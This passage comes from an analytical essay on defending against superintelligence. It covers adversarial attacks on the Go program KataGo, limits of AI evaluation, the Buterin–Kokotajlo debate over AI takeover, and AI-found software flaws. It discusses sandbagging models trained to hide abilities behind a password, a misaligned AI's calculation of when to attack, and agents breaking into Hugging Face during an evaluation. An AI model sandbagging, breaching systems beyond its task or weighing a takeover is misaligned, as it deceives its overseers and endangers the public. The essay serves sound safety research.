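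Their first program tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The team then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when passing could not affect the result. The first program lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

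Researchers then trained a second program against the patched version of KataGo, a Go program, and it found a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring.

KataGo plays better when it considers more positions before each move. The team judged KataGo much stronger than the best humans when it considers 4,096 positions a move, but the second program still won 97.3% of 1,000 games at that setting (95.7% against the patched version). When KataGo considered 10 million positions a move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, the second program won 72% of 50 games.

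The program that beat KataGo was bad at Go and lost to ordinary club players, even though KataGo beats professionals. The Elo formula, which assumes that a single number can describe each player's strength, would have given the program practically no chance against KataGo.

People could also use the trick. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the program's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, received two extra stones when he played KataGo in July 2026 and won 2–1, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Commentators considered the result remarkable. Shin won the deciding game with ordinary good play, avoiding fights and keeping territory.

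Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited either weakness before. Those games were evidence that KataGo could beat people who were trying to play well, but almost no evidence of how it would do against an opponent that played badly in one particular way.

### Defending KataGo, and attacking it again

From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which a ring was forming. By May 2023 the original ring program won none of 50 games against the retrained KataGo. Wang and colleagues then trained their program further against the new version, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 positions a move. It still used a ring, but built it slightly differently.

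*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), by an overlapping team, tested three defenses more systematically. The first was Wu's continued retraining. The second was nine rounds of training in which an attacker learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat the attacker. The third was a Go program built around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design. The researchers tested each defense against the original ring program and then trained new attackers specifically to beat that defense.

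| Defense | Original program's win rate | New attacker's win rate | Positions the defender considered per move against the new attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on ring positions, to December 2023 | 0% | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same, against a new kind of attack | 0% | 91% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Low single digits | 42% | 65,536 |
| The same, against a separately trained attacker | Low single digits | 81% | 512 |
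| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% | 65,536 |

Anyone who tested these defenses only with the original program would have concluded that all three worked. The new attackers also needed fairly little computing power. Tseng and colleagues raised the original program's win rate against one defense from 0% to 92% using 8% of the computing power that had gone into that defense. The attacker that won 81% of its games used less than 5%.

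But the defenses were partly effective. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the first attacker in the table won only 27% of games when KataGo considered 65,536 positions a move. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 positions won only 4% at 4,096. Wu added examples of the new attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024, and Tseng and colleagues responded with another attacker, which won 56% of games at 65,536 positions.

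Nearly all the successful attackers used rings. So after more than a year of training on examples of the ring attack, KataGo still had not learned to stop it in general, even though people can explain the defense to a novice. The one new kind of attack was the "gift attack" (second row), in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. These results are much better evidence that a new attacker can find more flaws of a known kind than that it can find new kinds.

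Wu gave a plausible explanation in the discussion under *Beyond the Board*. Ring fights vary in the size of the ring, what is inside it and which groups around it are also in danger, so a huge number are possible. Rings rarely appear when KataGo plays itself, so it has too few examples to learn from and is left with many separate flaws. Each attacker finds one or two of them, somewhat arbitrarily, and has no reason to look for more once it is winning. A defender who fixes those flaws therefore learns little about how many remain. Blinding, the repair for timing attacks, was a better fix because it removed something that every attack of that class needed.

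Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took relatively little computing. In their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. They think training against a much larger collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure, and they suggest defenses that change while an attacker is still learning. Their attackers always practiced on a frozen copy of the defender. A real defender could try to deny attackers such a copy, which would probably help a lot but not stop every attack. The original ring program beat two other strong programs it had never practiced against, one in 6.1% of games and the other in 3.5%.

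*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on the ring problem, combined a transformer with a conventional network, which lowered the estimated chance of falling for the attack from 70% to 24%. The paper measured this on 24 existing games by the original attack program. Tseng and colleagues' defenses also did well against that program, so the result does not show how the new network would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

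The superhuman system was the defender in these experiments, so they also offer some hope to people facing a superintelligence. A system can be far better than humans overall and still have a blind spot that an amateur can exploit. But Wang and colleagues needed a copy of KataGo and a great deal of practice against it to find the blind spot, and people are unlikely to get either with a hostile superintelligence.

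### Why defenders cannot simply get a better tester

The real adversary does not exist yet, so testers have to use the best AI they have, and they may not be drawing out its full ability. In *GPT-Red* (2026), which is about training AI systems to find attacks, one model with no further training succeeded more often when it had more attempts and could learn from its earlier ones. Its measured ability therefore depended partly on the testers' effort. A test result shows that a model can do at least this well, and more effort might show that it can do better. *Declare and Justify* (2024) lists adequate effort among the assumptions behind AI evaluations and asks how anyone could tell when it was adequate.

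*Declare and Justify* also lists the assumption that testers have thought of every route to harm. Google DeepMind's safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model shows how this assumption can fail. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals unless it was as stealthy as the best humans and understood its own situation, and used tests to argue that it lacked these abilities. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) responds with two disasters that required no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. An AI with the right access might therefore have done severe harm without stealth, even if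 every test of stealth was accurate.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether testers could catch this. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do worse on some tests unless they received a password. A second team had 160 hours of working time to determine which models were sandbagging. It identified one, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three normal models, so it got only one of the five right. After another 80 hours, in which it could also train the models, it got two right. Random guessing would have got two or three right on average.

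The most useful finding was that training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance every time. The same training improved some honest models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that models with passwords may be easier to fix than models that hide their abilities for reasons of their own. Their experiment was also small, with one team of testers.

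Sandbagging matters for d/acc because it could make a dangerous model look harmless, and because a model that defenders used as a tester could make a weak defense look strong by holding back. A capable tester that does try hard can also cause damage, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026.

### Making up for a weak tester

#### Extra knowledge, access or time

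Defenders can give testers advantages that the real attacker would lack, such as the full design of the defense, a copy to practice on or months to work. The image-classifier studies show that knowing the design can help a lot, and *GPT-Red* shows that more attempts help too. Defenders who rely on this approach assume that these advantages can make up for the testers' lower ability.

In chess, extra material can make up for a difference in ability, and the odds games against Leela show roughly how much is needed. Nobody has run a comparable test with a superintelligence, so nobody knows whether full access to the source code would make up for all of a weaker attacker's disadvantage or only a small part of it.

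Extra time probably makes up for a lack of ability best when an attack requires searching many possibilities that the testers already understand. It helps less when they lack an idea or fact that the attack depends on, as programmers did before the discovery of Rowhammer.

#### Safety margins

Defenders can require a defense to beat attackers much stronger than the ones they expect, just as engineers build bridges to carry several times the expected load. This works well if the attacker's strength and the defense's strength can be measured on the same scale. For example, each extra bit in a random key doubles the work of guessing it, so a designer can add as much margin against guessing as they like. But a longer key gives no protection from a thief who copies it.

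KataGo's huge margin in search did not stop the ring program from winning most of their games. KataGo was already superhuman when it considered 4,096 positions a move. Raising that to 10 million, about 2,400 times as many, reduced the ring program's win rate only from 97% to 72%.

AI developers also use margins in time. If a model stays below an alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that the models it develops before the next regular test will not reach the dangerous level either. This assumes that ability will not jump between tests. The external reviewers pointed out that the company is trying to improve some of these abilities because they make its products more useful. Developers rarely spell out such assumptions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 10 of 12 companies at 10% or lower on explaining what must be true for their assurance measures to work.

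#### Extrapolating from stronger and stronger attackers

Defenders can test a defense against a series of increasingly capable attackers and measure how quickly its performance drops. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to more than 600 pairings of an attacking language model and a target. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The paper uses these results to fit a curve that predicts an attacker's success from the gap in capability between the two.

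Suppose a defense fails 0.1% of the time against one generation of attacker and 1% against the next (invented figures). If the odds of failure keep growing by the same factor, the defense would fail about 9%, 51% and 91% of the time against the next three generations. A defense that stops 99% of attacks could therefore be nearly useless three generations later. Testers also need enough trials to see the trend. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, 300 trials would show no failures about 74% of the time.

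This method assumes that the curve keeps its shape beyond the strongest attacker tested and that none of the attackers is holding back. It works only if the weaker attackers sometimes succeed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed completely in the Zero Energy test, so there was no slope from which to predict how well its successors would do.

The method also depends on the assumption that general ability predicts ability to attack. The ring program is a counterexample, since it beat KataGo despite being far weaker at Go. Both results can be right, because Panfilov and colleagues' attackers imitated human testers, whereas the ring program had practiced against one particular opponent. But a superintelligence could also practice against a copy of a particular defense, and a curve drawn from attackers that had not practiced this way would probably overstate the defense's safety.

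## The dispute over d/acc and superintelligence, 2023 to 2025

Nobody can test a defense against a superintelligence, so the debate over d/acc has mostly been about how an attack by one would go. Buterin made a general case for defensive technology in 2023, and by 2025 he was replying directly to people who expect a superintelligence to kill everyone.

*My techno-optimism* appeared a month after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto calling for faster, market-driven technological progress. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but argued that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that maximizing profit will not automatically produce the technologies that make people safer. The people he thanked for comments included Nate Soares, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*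 (2023), thought the essay combined ideas that people often see as conflicting.

In *d/acc*, Buterin wrote that the most compelling criticism he had heard came from AI safety researchers, who said his plan would be fine if the world had half a century to prepare, but that AI as capable as people might be three years away and superintelligence another three. His own example of d/acc at work was set in 2042. In it, an outbreak of a dangerous new virus ends within two months because buildings already have good air filters and 60% of people wear masks or stay home when cheap testers signal that they should. Defenses that were ready in 2042 would be too late against a superintelligence in 2031. So Buterin's wider program also includes ways to reduce the danger or gain time, such as AI tools that people steer closely and the ability to pause most of the world's large-scale computing for a year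 or two.

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others, describes how AI might become superhuman within two years. In its darker ending, a misaligned system called Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone in 2030 with engineered diseases that spread unnoticed. In *My response to AI 2027*, published in July 2025, Buterin accepted most of the story for the sake of argument but disputed this ending. He objected that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly the same, even though cancer and aging have been cured by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, he wrote, the second-strongest can install filters and sensors in people's buildings.

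### Why Buterin expects software defenders to win

Buterin expects attackers to do well at first and then to run out of flaws:

1. At first, only the attacker has a superintelligent bug finder, and it finds many flaws in software that people already use.
2. Similar tools become widely available.
3. Developers run these tools on every new version before releasing it.
4. An attacker with an equally good tool finds little or nothing, because the developer has already fixed what it would find.

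Developers have the advantage of searching for flaws first. To support his optimism, Buterin extrapolated a chart of falling bug rates per thousand lines of code from a survey written by an AI research tool. This is fairly weak evidence, and a falling rate is not enough by itself. A program with a million lines and one flaw per thousand lines has 1,000 flaws. If the rate falls a hundredfold, ten remain, and an attacker may need only one. Flaws would have to disappear almost completely from the code that matters.

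Buterin expects two kinds of bug to survive. The first arises because human intentions are complicated, so the main difficulty is working out what people want the code to do. The second is in components that are not critical to security, where he thinks companies will use better tools to write more software instead of safer software. He argues that neither kind affects whether an attacker can take over "the thing keeping us alive".

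That depends on keeping critical systems separate from everything else, which people often fail to do. In 2013 thieves reached the payment systems of the retailer Target after stealing a login from a refrigeration contractor. Buterin addressed this problem in May 2026, when he suggested dividing software into a highly secure, verified core and less important parts that run in sandboxes, as EtherWorld reported in *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future*.

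Mistakes about intention are harder to keep out of critical code. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's empty theorem about power failures, for example, concerned the kernel itself.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had escaped detection for years. This supports Buterin's forecast about what defenders will be able to do. But the second step, in which everyone gets the tools, was incomplete that year. The programmer antirez, who created the database Redis, wrote that open-source maintainers outside the AI companies' security programs were missing bugs they could otherwise find, while determined attackers could train openly available models to find bugs.

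Checking code before release also doesn't protect code already in use. In *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (2026), the security entrepreneur Casey Ellis describes an airport computer still running Windows XP because other software on it depends on something older than the iPhone. A superintelligence could attack that computer during the first step, which might last decades for some equipment.

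Buterin also gave an argument that does not depend on any trend. *AI 2027* imagines 100 million superintelligent copies, each thinking 2,400 times faster than a person. If all of them could not produce code without serious flaws, he wrote, people should reconsider whether superintelligence is as powerful as the scenario assumes. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks a superintelligence could do almost anything except write secure software. However, finding one flaw is usually much easier than removing them all, so an AI could be extremely good at finding flaws and still fail to write code without them. The argument also assumes that some of the copies work for the defenders.

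### How much each defense against disease contributes

Buterin's answer to the engineered diseases was to combine several partial defenses. He suggested that better air filtering, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light might cut transmission 4-fold. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, so that they can isolate, might cut it 3-fold, and a modest boost to the immune defenses of the airways 1.5-fold. Together that gives

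4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

A disease's basic reproduction number, R0, is the number of people an average case infects when nobody is immune. Measles is one of the most contagious diseases known, with an R0 usually put at 12 to 18. An outbreak shrinks if each case infects fewer than one other person on average. The table shows how measles would spread with all three defenses and with one of them missing.

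| Defenses working | Total reduction | People infected by each measles case |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 18-fold | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| No immune boost | 12-fold | 1.0 to 1.5 |
| No rapid testing | 6-fold | 2.0 to 3.0 |
| No cleaner air | 4.5-fold | 2.7 to 4.0 |

With all three in place, measles just about stops spreading. At the low end of the range, an outbreak that began with 100 people would infect about 200 more and die out. Without cleaner air, also at the low end, the fifth round of infections alone would include about 13,500 people. The three defenses therefore have almost no margin against measles, and losing any one would let it spread or, at best, leave it on the edge of spreading. Buterin put the total reduction at 10- to 20-fold and thought much larger reductions were possible. At 10-fold, each measles case would still infect 1.2 to 1.8 people.

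Multiplying the three numbers also assumes that each defense works equally well on the spread that the others don't prevent, which may be false. If rapid testing keeps infected people out of offices and schools, a larger share of the remaining spread will happen at home and at close range, where filters probably help less. If cleaner air cut the remaining spread only 2-fold, the total reduction would be 9-fold and each case would infect 1.3 to 2.0 people.

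The defenses could also fail together. Filters, lamps and electronic tests all need electricity, so an attacker who shut down the power grid might leave only the immune boost working, and each measles case would then infect 8 to 12 people. Cleaner air would also cut total transmission only 1.6-fold, instead of 4-fold, if half of all transmission happened in places without it.

An engineered disease might not behave like measles, and the 3-fold reduction from testing requires tests that can detect a disease nobody has seen before. Buterin proposed sensors that would detect unfamiliar genetic sequences in the environment. Filters and ventilation work without identifying the disease. His estimate is a good argument that a society could make airborne attacks much harder with technology that mostly exists or is in development. It would support a claim of safety only if the defenses had a much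 larger safety margin.

### Three preconditions, and deterrence by partial failure

Buterin acknowledged that collective defenses like these would work only if three other things were true:

1. Local authorities, human or AI, run the world's physical security, and the hostile AI does not control all of them.
2. The hostile AI cannot hack every other country's or city's defenses at once and disable them.
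3. The hostile AI does not control the world's information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves.

He thought the first was uncertain and would depend on what governments choose to buy and build. His argument about software supports the second. For the third, he proposed a less uniform information system and personal AI assistants that run on people's own devices and are loyal to their users. If time is short, politicians, civil servants and key programmers could get these assistants first, because their decisions matter most.

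The preconditions are linked, because an AI that persuaded enough officials to trust it could also persuade them to buy its security systems. Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who commented on the essay, doubted that American police forces using separate AI systems could match a national military run by one AI. He thought it more plausible that a government would give different military units different AI systems, though those could all be misaligned.

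Buterin called a war fought with engineered diseases extremely dangerous no matter what defenders did, and he did not claim that people would win it. But he thought a high probability that an attack would at least partly fail could deter an AI that already held a powerful position, because the AI might prefer to keep what it had.

The condition for deterrence can be written down. Suppose the AI puts a value of *W* on a successful takeover, *L* on the aftermath of a failed attack and *S* on not attacking. If it maximizes expected value, it attacks only when its probability of success, *p*, satisfies

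*p* > (*S* − *L*) / (*W* − *L*).

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100 and a failed attack at 0 (these values are invented). A powerful AI that expects to get most of what it wants peacefully might value the present arrangement at 90. It would attack only if it were more than 90% sure of success, so a 15% chance of failure would deter it. An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon might value the present arrangement at 20. It would attack if it were more than 20% sure of success, so defenses that worked 70% of the time would not deter it.

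Deterrence also weakens if a failed attack would do the AI little harm. Suppose the AI would probably win the war that followed, so that *L* is 80. Then even the contented AI would attack if its chance of immediate success were above 50%.

The calculation also assumes that the AI decides only once whether to attack. An AI that expected its chances to improve could wait and attack later, and the defenses would then only delay the attack. The delay might still be very valuable if people used the time well.

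### Methods that nobody listed

Buterin built his case by addressing disease, hacking and persuasion in turn, so it is open to Demski's objection that a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any people can list. Cody Albert, another commenter, pointed out that *AI 2027* uses bioweapons because readers can easily imagine them. Naming the method a superintelligence would actually choose would require thinking like one.

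The objection has some force. Buterin himself noted that his disease defenses do not cover mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules) or mosquito-sized killer drones, though he thought neither could bring a sudden, clean victory. A commenter called Viliam added that an AI could first discourage people from preparing and then attack in several ways at once, while Buterin mostly considered methods of attack one at a time.

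But Demski's point supports less than it may seem to, because a method can be better than anything people would think of and still fail, as an excellent chess player can lose without a queen. Some of Buterin's proposals also do not depend on his list. Proofs cover every input to a program, and several independent authorities would be harder to defeat by any method. If the bioweapons in *AI 2027* are only an illustration, the ease with which they succeed is not evidence that a takeover would be easy, and the critics have to rely on the general argument that smarter opponents find surprising strategies.

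That general argument gained some support in December 2026, when the American government and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to new kinds of encryption after advances in cryptography. In *AI #197* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responded that AI will gain abilities nobody was considering in advance, and that anyone who says it will only do a given list of things is "reasoning from a bad premise". But many experts had anticipated broken encryption and spent years designing replacements in case someone built a large quantum computer, and those preparations are useful even if the danger comes from another source.

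### Defenses that arrive late

Yudkowsky commented before reading Buterin's essay, but he was answering a common hope behind d/acc, that defensive AI will stay ahead of destructive AI if progress is gradual. He asked where he could find an AI that talks people out of psychosis brought on by chatbots, and why nobody had built one before the problem appeared. He added that even after Covid, governments had not shut down gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, let alone invested massively in defenses against the next pandemic.

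This objection is about institutions, and it would apply even if every defense worked perfectly. IBM's early protection of DES against differential cryptanalysis is an exception to the pattern. Yudkowsky himself later described another attempt to prepare early. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) wrote that Anthropic had discovered by March 2026 that its model Mythos could hack as well as a national government, and in April announced Project Glasswing to prevent a cybersecurity crisis. A delay of about a month is quick, but the company started only after the model had the ability, and a model with hostile aims could have used that month.

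Buterin agreed that many of his countermeasures would be unrealistic to deploy quickly in today's world, but said that the technology in *AI 2027* would make deployment much faster. He had also suggested in *d/acc* that the owners of equipment be legally liable if an AI hijacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe, to encourage them to prepare early. A power company, for example, would then have a financial reason to secure its network before an attack. Liability might motivate owners to protect themselves against ordinary disasters, but it would matter much less for an attack that nobody expected the courts to survive.

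### Kokotajlo's challenge and what he conceded

Kokotajlo asked Buterin to write his own version of *AI 2027*, with a page on the defensive work people could start immediately, a page on where events diverge from the original, and up to three pages on what happens until 2035. It had to show misaligned AIs failing to take over even though corporate and political leaders already trusted them, or explain why those leaders did not trust them. Kokotajlo said he hoped he was wrong, but he predicted that Buterin would struggle to say who builds each defense and when, because by the time anyone could build tools to resist the AI's persuasion, the AI might already be undermining the people building them.

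This is a reasonable test, since readers of a list of promising technologies can miss that two of them are needed before either is ready. But a plausible story is weak evidence, because readers can find a detailed scenario more convincing than a vague one even though each added detail makes it less likely. This applies to *AI 2027* as much as to any reply.

Kokotajlo also conceded several points. He said his gut feeling was that events would be messier than *AI 2027* describes, perhaps more like a war than a single clean strike, and that he and his co-authors had kept the story simple partly to save words. He agreed that longer timelines would leave more room to build and deploy defenses, and said that he and his co-authors did not expect events to move quite as fast as in the scenario. He also agreed that a rival company with an aligned superintelligence could, if it prepared carefully,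 defeat any particular method of attack, including bioweapons.

Kokotajlo accepted that Buterin's three preconditions might be enough to prevent an instant, total victory by the AI, but he still doubted that they would prevent it from winning the war. A French power grid that no superintelligence could hack would not save France from an army of robots built by the American and Chinese economies. If he is right, a failed first strike would do the AI relatively little harm, which is when deterrence is weakest.

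### Disagreements about facts and about assumptions

Researchers can test some of the disputed claims. They can install air filters and ultraviolet lamps in some schools and not others, then compare how much disease spreads. They can count how many serious flaws each new AI model finds in code that earlier models have already checked. They can measure how long power companies and hospitals take to install new defenses. Buterin's software forecast has been fairly accurate about what the tools can do, but the critics have been more accurate about how slowly the benefits reach old or poorly funded systems.

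The larger disagreement is about who has powerful AI when the attack comes. Buterin assumes that defenders have trustworthy AI that is only slightly weaker than the attacker's. *AI 2027* does not specify what happened to the leading companies' rivals, but Kokotajlo imagined that the leaders had merged with them, bought them or driven them out of business during 2028. Misaligned AIs would then develop nearly all the new technology and could leave out the defenses that mattered. He also objected that in the scenario's darker ending nobody has learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the personal assistants that Buterin wants for resisting persuasion could not exist.

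Buterin and Kokotajlo nearly agree on what would follow from each assumption. Buterin wrote that defense is unrealistic "precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead". Kokotajlo accepted that defenses could work if several companies stayed close to the frontier and at least one had an aligned AI. Kokotajlo's co-author Scott Alexander went further in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He expected the balance to favor defenders if the leading AIs were aligned and only weaker, openly available ones were dangerous.

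To use invented figures, suppose both sides agreed that defense works 80% of the time when defenders have comparable, trustworthy AI and 5% of the time when they do not. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that defenders will have such AI would give defense about a 58% chance of working overall, and someone who thinks the chance is 15% would give it about 16%. The two could therefore disagree sharply about d/acc without disagreeing about any particular defense. Demski's objection is different because it is also a reason to lower the 80%.

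Buterin's later writing focuses on this assumption, which he thinks people can partly control. In 2025 he supported slowing superintelligence down and said that his arguments became stronger the longer it took to arrive. By November 2026 he considered attempts to slow AI down hopeless, as Dobler reported in *Vitalik Buterin warnt* (2026). In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he criticized Alexander's plan for safety-minded companies to race ahead, pause just before AI becomes truly dangerous, and release an aligned system at the last possible moment. Buterin claimed no more than medium confidence in any of his views.

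Buterin would rather spread defensive AI tools widely enough that no organization has a decisive advantage, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). He also suggested physically splitting a powerful model's weights, the numbers that make it work, among several jurisdictions. Kokotajlo shares Buterin's worry about relying on a single dominant AI but prefers international control of AI development, because he thinks it could work even if attackers generally have the advantage.

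## Whether AI finds new kinds of attack or more of the familiar ones, 2024 to 2026

Demski argued, against Buterin, that a superintelligence would find methods of attack nobody had listed. By December 2026, much weaker AI systems had searched a great deal of software and several ciphers for flaws, so we can check how much of what they found was new.

A discovery can be new to different degrees:

1. A new instance is another flaw of a known kind, in a place where nobody had noticed it. A second batch of loosely cut lock pins would be one.
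2. A new technique breaks an assumption that attackers already knew how to break, but in a different way that usually works on many targets. The version of return-oriented programming that needed no "return" instructions is an example.
3. A new class breaks an assumption that earlier attacks had left alone, as Rowhammer did with the assumption that reading memory changes nothing.

Whether an attack is a new class or a new technique within a known class depends on how broadly the broken assumption is stated. If the assumption is that computers reveal only their intended outputs, then Kocher's timing attack and Spectre both broke it, and Spectre was not a new class. A more useful test for a defender is whether the fix for the known class would have stopped the new attack. Blinding, the fix for Kocher's attack, does nothing against Spectre, so for a defender, Spectre is a new class.

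New classes of software flaw are rare, whether people or AI systems are searching for them. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that most of the flaws people discover each year are variants of known patterns. Human researchers therefore spend much of their time looking for those patterns in new places. Language models suit this work because they generalize from examples and there is a huge public record of past flaws.

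New classes of attack are so rare that it is hard to conclude much from an AI not having found one. Suppose one in 10,000 flaws that people discover opens a new class (an invented figure). An AI as inventive as people would then have about a 61% chance of finding no new class among its first 5,000 flaws, since (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 0.61.

### Old flaws in well-tested software

In 2024, Google researchers showed an AI agent called Big Sleep recent changes to the database program SQLite and asked it to look for related mistakes. It found one memory flaw, which was news at the time. In January 2026, a release of OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, fixed twelve zero-days. The company AISLE said its AI system had found all twelve, and Schneier (2026) quoted its account with approval in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*.

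Three of the twelve flaws had been in the code since 1998–2000, even though testers had used millions of hours of processor time on fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. The worst flaw was a buffer overflow that someone might be able to exploit over a network. Attackers have used buffer overflows for decades, so this was a valuable new instance of a familiar kind of flaw. A reader of Schneier's blog guessed that the AI was searching the code for kinds of flaws it already knew about.

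*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., April 2026) describes what Anthropic's model Mythos found when given a program and asked for a security flaw. The oldest flaw, which dated back 27 years, let anyone on the network crash a computer running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD's programmers had assumed that no number could be both below one limit and above a higher one, but the counters wrap around like a car's odometer, so some numbers met both conditions. A 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg arose because the number its programmers had reserved to mean "no owner" could also be a real owner's label.

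Mythos reported thousands of other flaws that it rated high or critical in severity. Human experts reviewed 198 of its reports and gave the same severity rating in 89% of them.

The OpenBSD and FFmpeg programmers had each made a false assumption that concerned only a small part of one program. Both flaws led to invalid uses of memory, which memory-safe languages are designed to prevent, so both were new instances of a familiar kind of flaw. Mythos's exploits were also ingenious uses of known methods. Mythos combined four flaws to break out of a web browser, and it took over a FreeBSD server with return-oriented programming, a technique that was 19 years old by then.

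The lack of unfamiliar kinds of flaw is partly because Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory flaws. They did so partly because a standard tool can check whether a reported memory flaw is real. They sent Firefox's developers 112 reports from an earlier model, and all were real.

The maintainers of curl, a file-transfer program with more than 20 billion installations, were less impressed by Mythos. In May, someone with access to the model used it to scan about 178,000 lines of curl's code. The report listed five confirmed vulnerabilities, but the maintainers accepted only one, which they considered minor. Three were false alarms about behavior that curl's documentation already described, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The maintainers had also tried several other AI tools and read many AI-assisted reports from outsiders. They said the tools found new instances of familiar kinds of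 error, and they had never seen an AI find a flaw of a new kind.

This is good evidence about the AI tools of early 2026, but studying one program's source code is unlikely to reveal a new class of attack. Nobody could have discovered Rowhammer by reading curl's code, because the weakness is in the memory chips.

The scan also gives some evidence about whether flaws run out as defenders fix them. Earlier AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and Mythos then found one minor vulnerability and about twenty other bugs. Buterin forecast this sort of decline. However, curl is a small program with unusually careful maintainers, and they were still receiving new reports.

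### Mistakes that do not make a program crash

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes the first zero-day exploit that the group believes criminals developed with AI. The exploit let someone with a valid password skip the second login check on a popular administration tool. Its textbook style, tutorial-like comments and made-up severity score led the group to infer that a model had helped develop it. The group warned the software's maker and may have prevented a planned mass attack.

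The tool's developer had written an exception into the login check for a case that should not have been trusted. The mistake never crashed the program, so fuzzing would probably have missed it. A language model can compare what code does with what its developer seems to have intended. CSET had described logic flaws as difficult for automated methods, and Google Threat Intelligence Group says that models still struggle with the complicated permission rules of large organizations.

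Programmers have made mistakes like this for as long as programs have had logins, so the flaw is a new instance of a familiar kind. It still supports the critics more than another buffer overflow would, because the model had apparently found a false assumption about whom to trust. That assumption was visible in the code. A false assumption that nobody has written down, such as the one Rowhammer broke, is probably much harder for a model to find.

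Attackers also seem to use AI mainly to find familiar flaws. The group saw hackers experimenting with an add-on that gives a model a knowledge base of more than 85,000 past cases. North Korean hackers sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze flaws already on record.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the types of vulnerability that people discover, which may be evidence of something newer. Half of the flaws the group attributed to AI allowed remote code execution, meaning an attacker can run programs on the victim's machine from elsewhere. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) puts the figure for other flaws at 26%. The group also rated 58% of the AI-found flaws as medium risk, compared with 28% of the others.

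But these figures describe what an attacker can do with a flaw, and a very old kind of flaw can have serious consequences. The group itself thought that much of the difference came from researchers pointing AI agents at critical infrastructure. That could in principle explain the entire gap. Suppose that 60% of the flaws in critical software allow remote code execution and 20% of the flaws elsewhere do, no matter who finds them. If 75% of the AI-found flaws and 15% of the others are in critical software, then the overall shares are

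AI-found: 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%

others: 0.15 × 60% + 0.85 × 20% = 26%.

The 60%, 20%, 75% and 15% are invented, but they reproduce Google's two figures without any difference in how AI and people find flaws.

### A system built to invent attacks

James Kettle, director of research at the web-security company PortSwigger, tested the question much more directly in *Can AI do novel security research?* (2026). He built a system called the HTTP Terminator to invent attack techniques and try them on live websites whose owners permit testing. He chose an attack class he had studied for four years so that he could tell an original idea from a copy.

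The class is called HTTP desync attacks. Many websites have a front-end server that passes different visitors' requests to a back-end server over a shared connection. Designers assume the two servers agree on where each request ends. If the servers disagree, part of one visitor's request can interfere with the next visitor's, and an attacker may receive replies meant for someone else.

#### The rediscovery test

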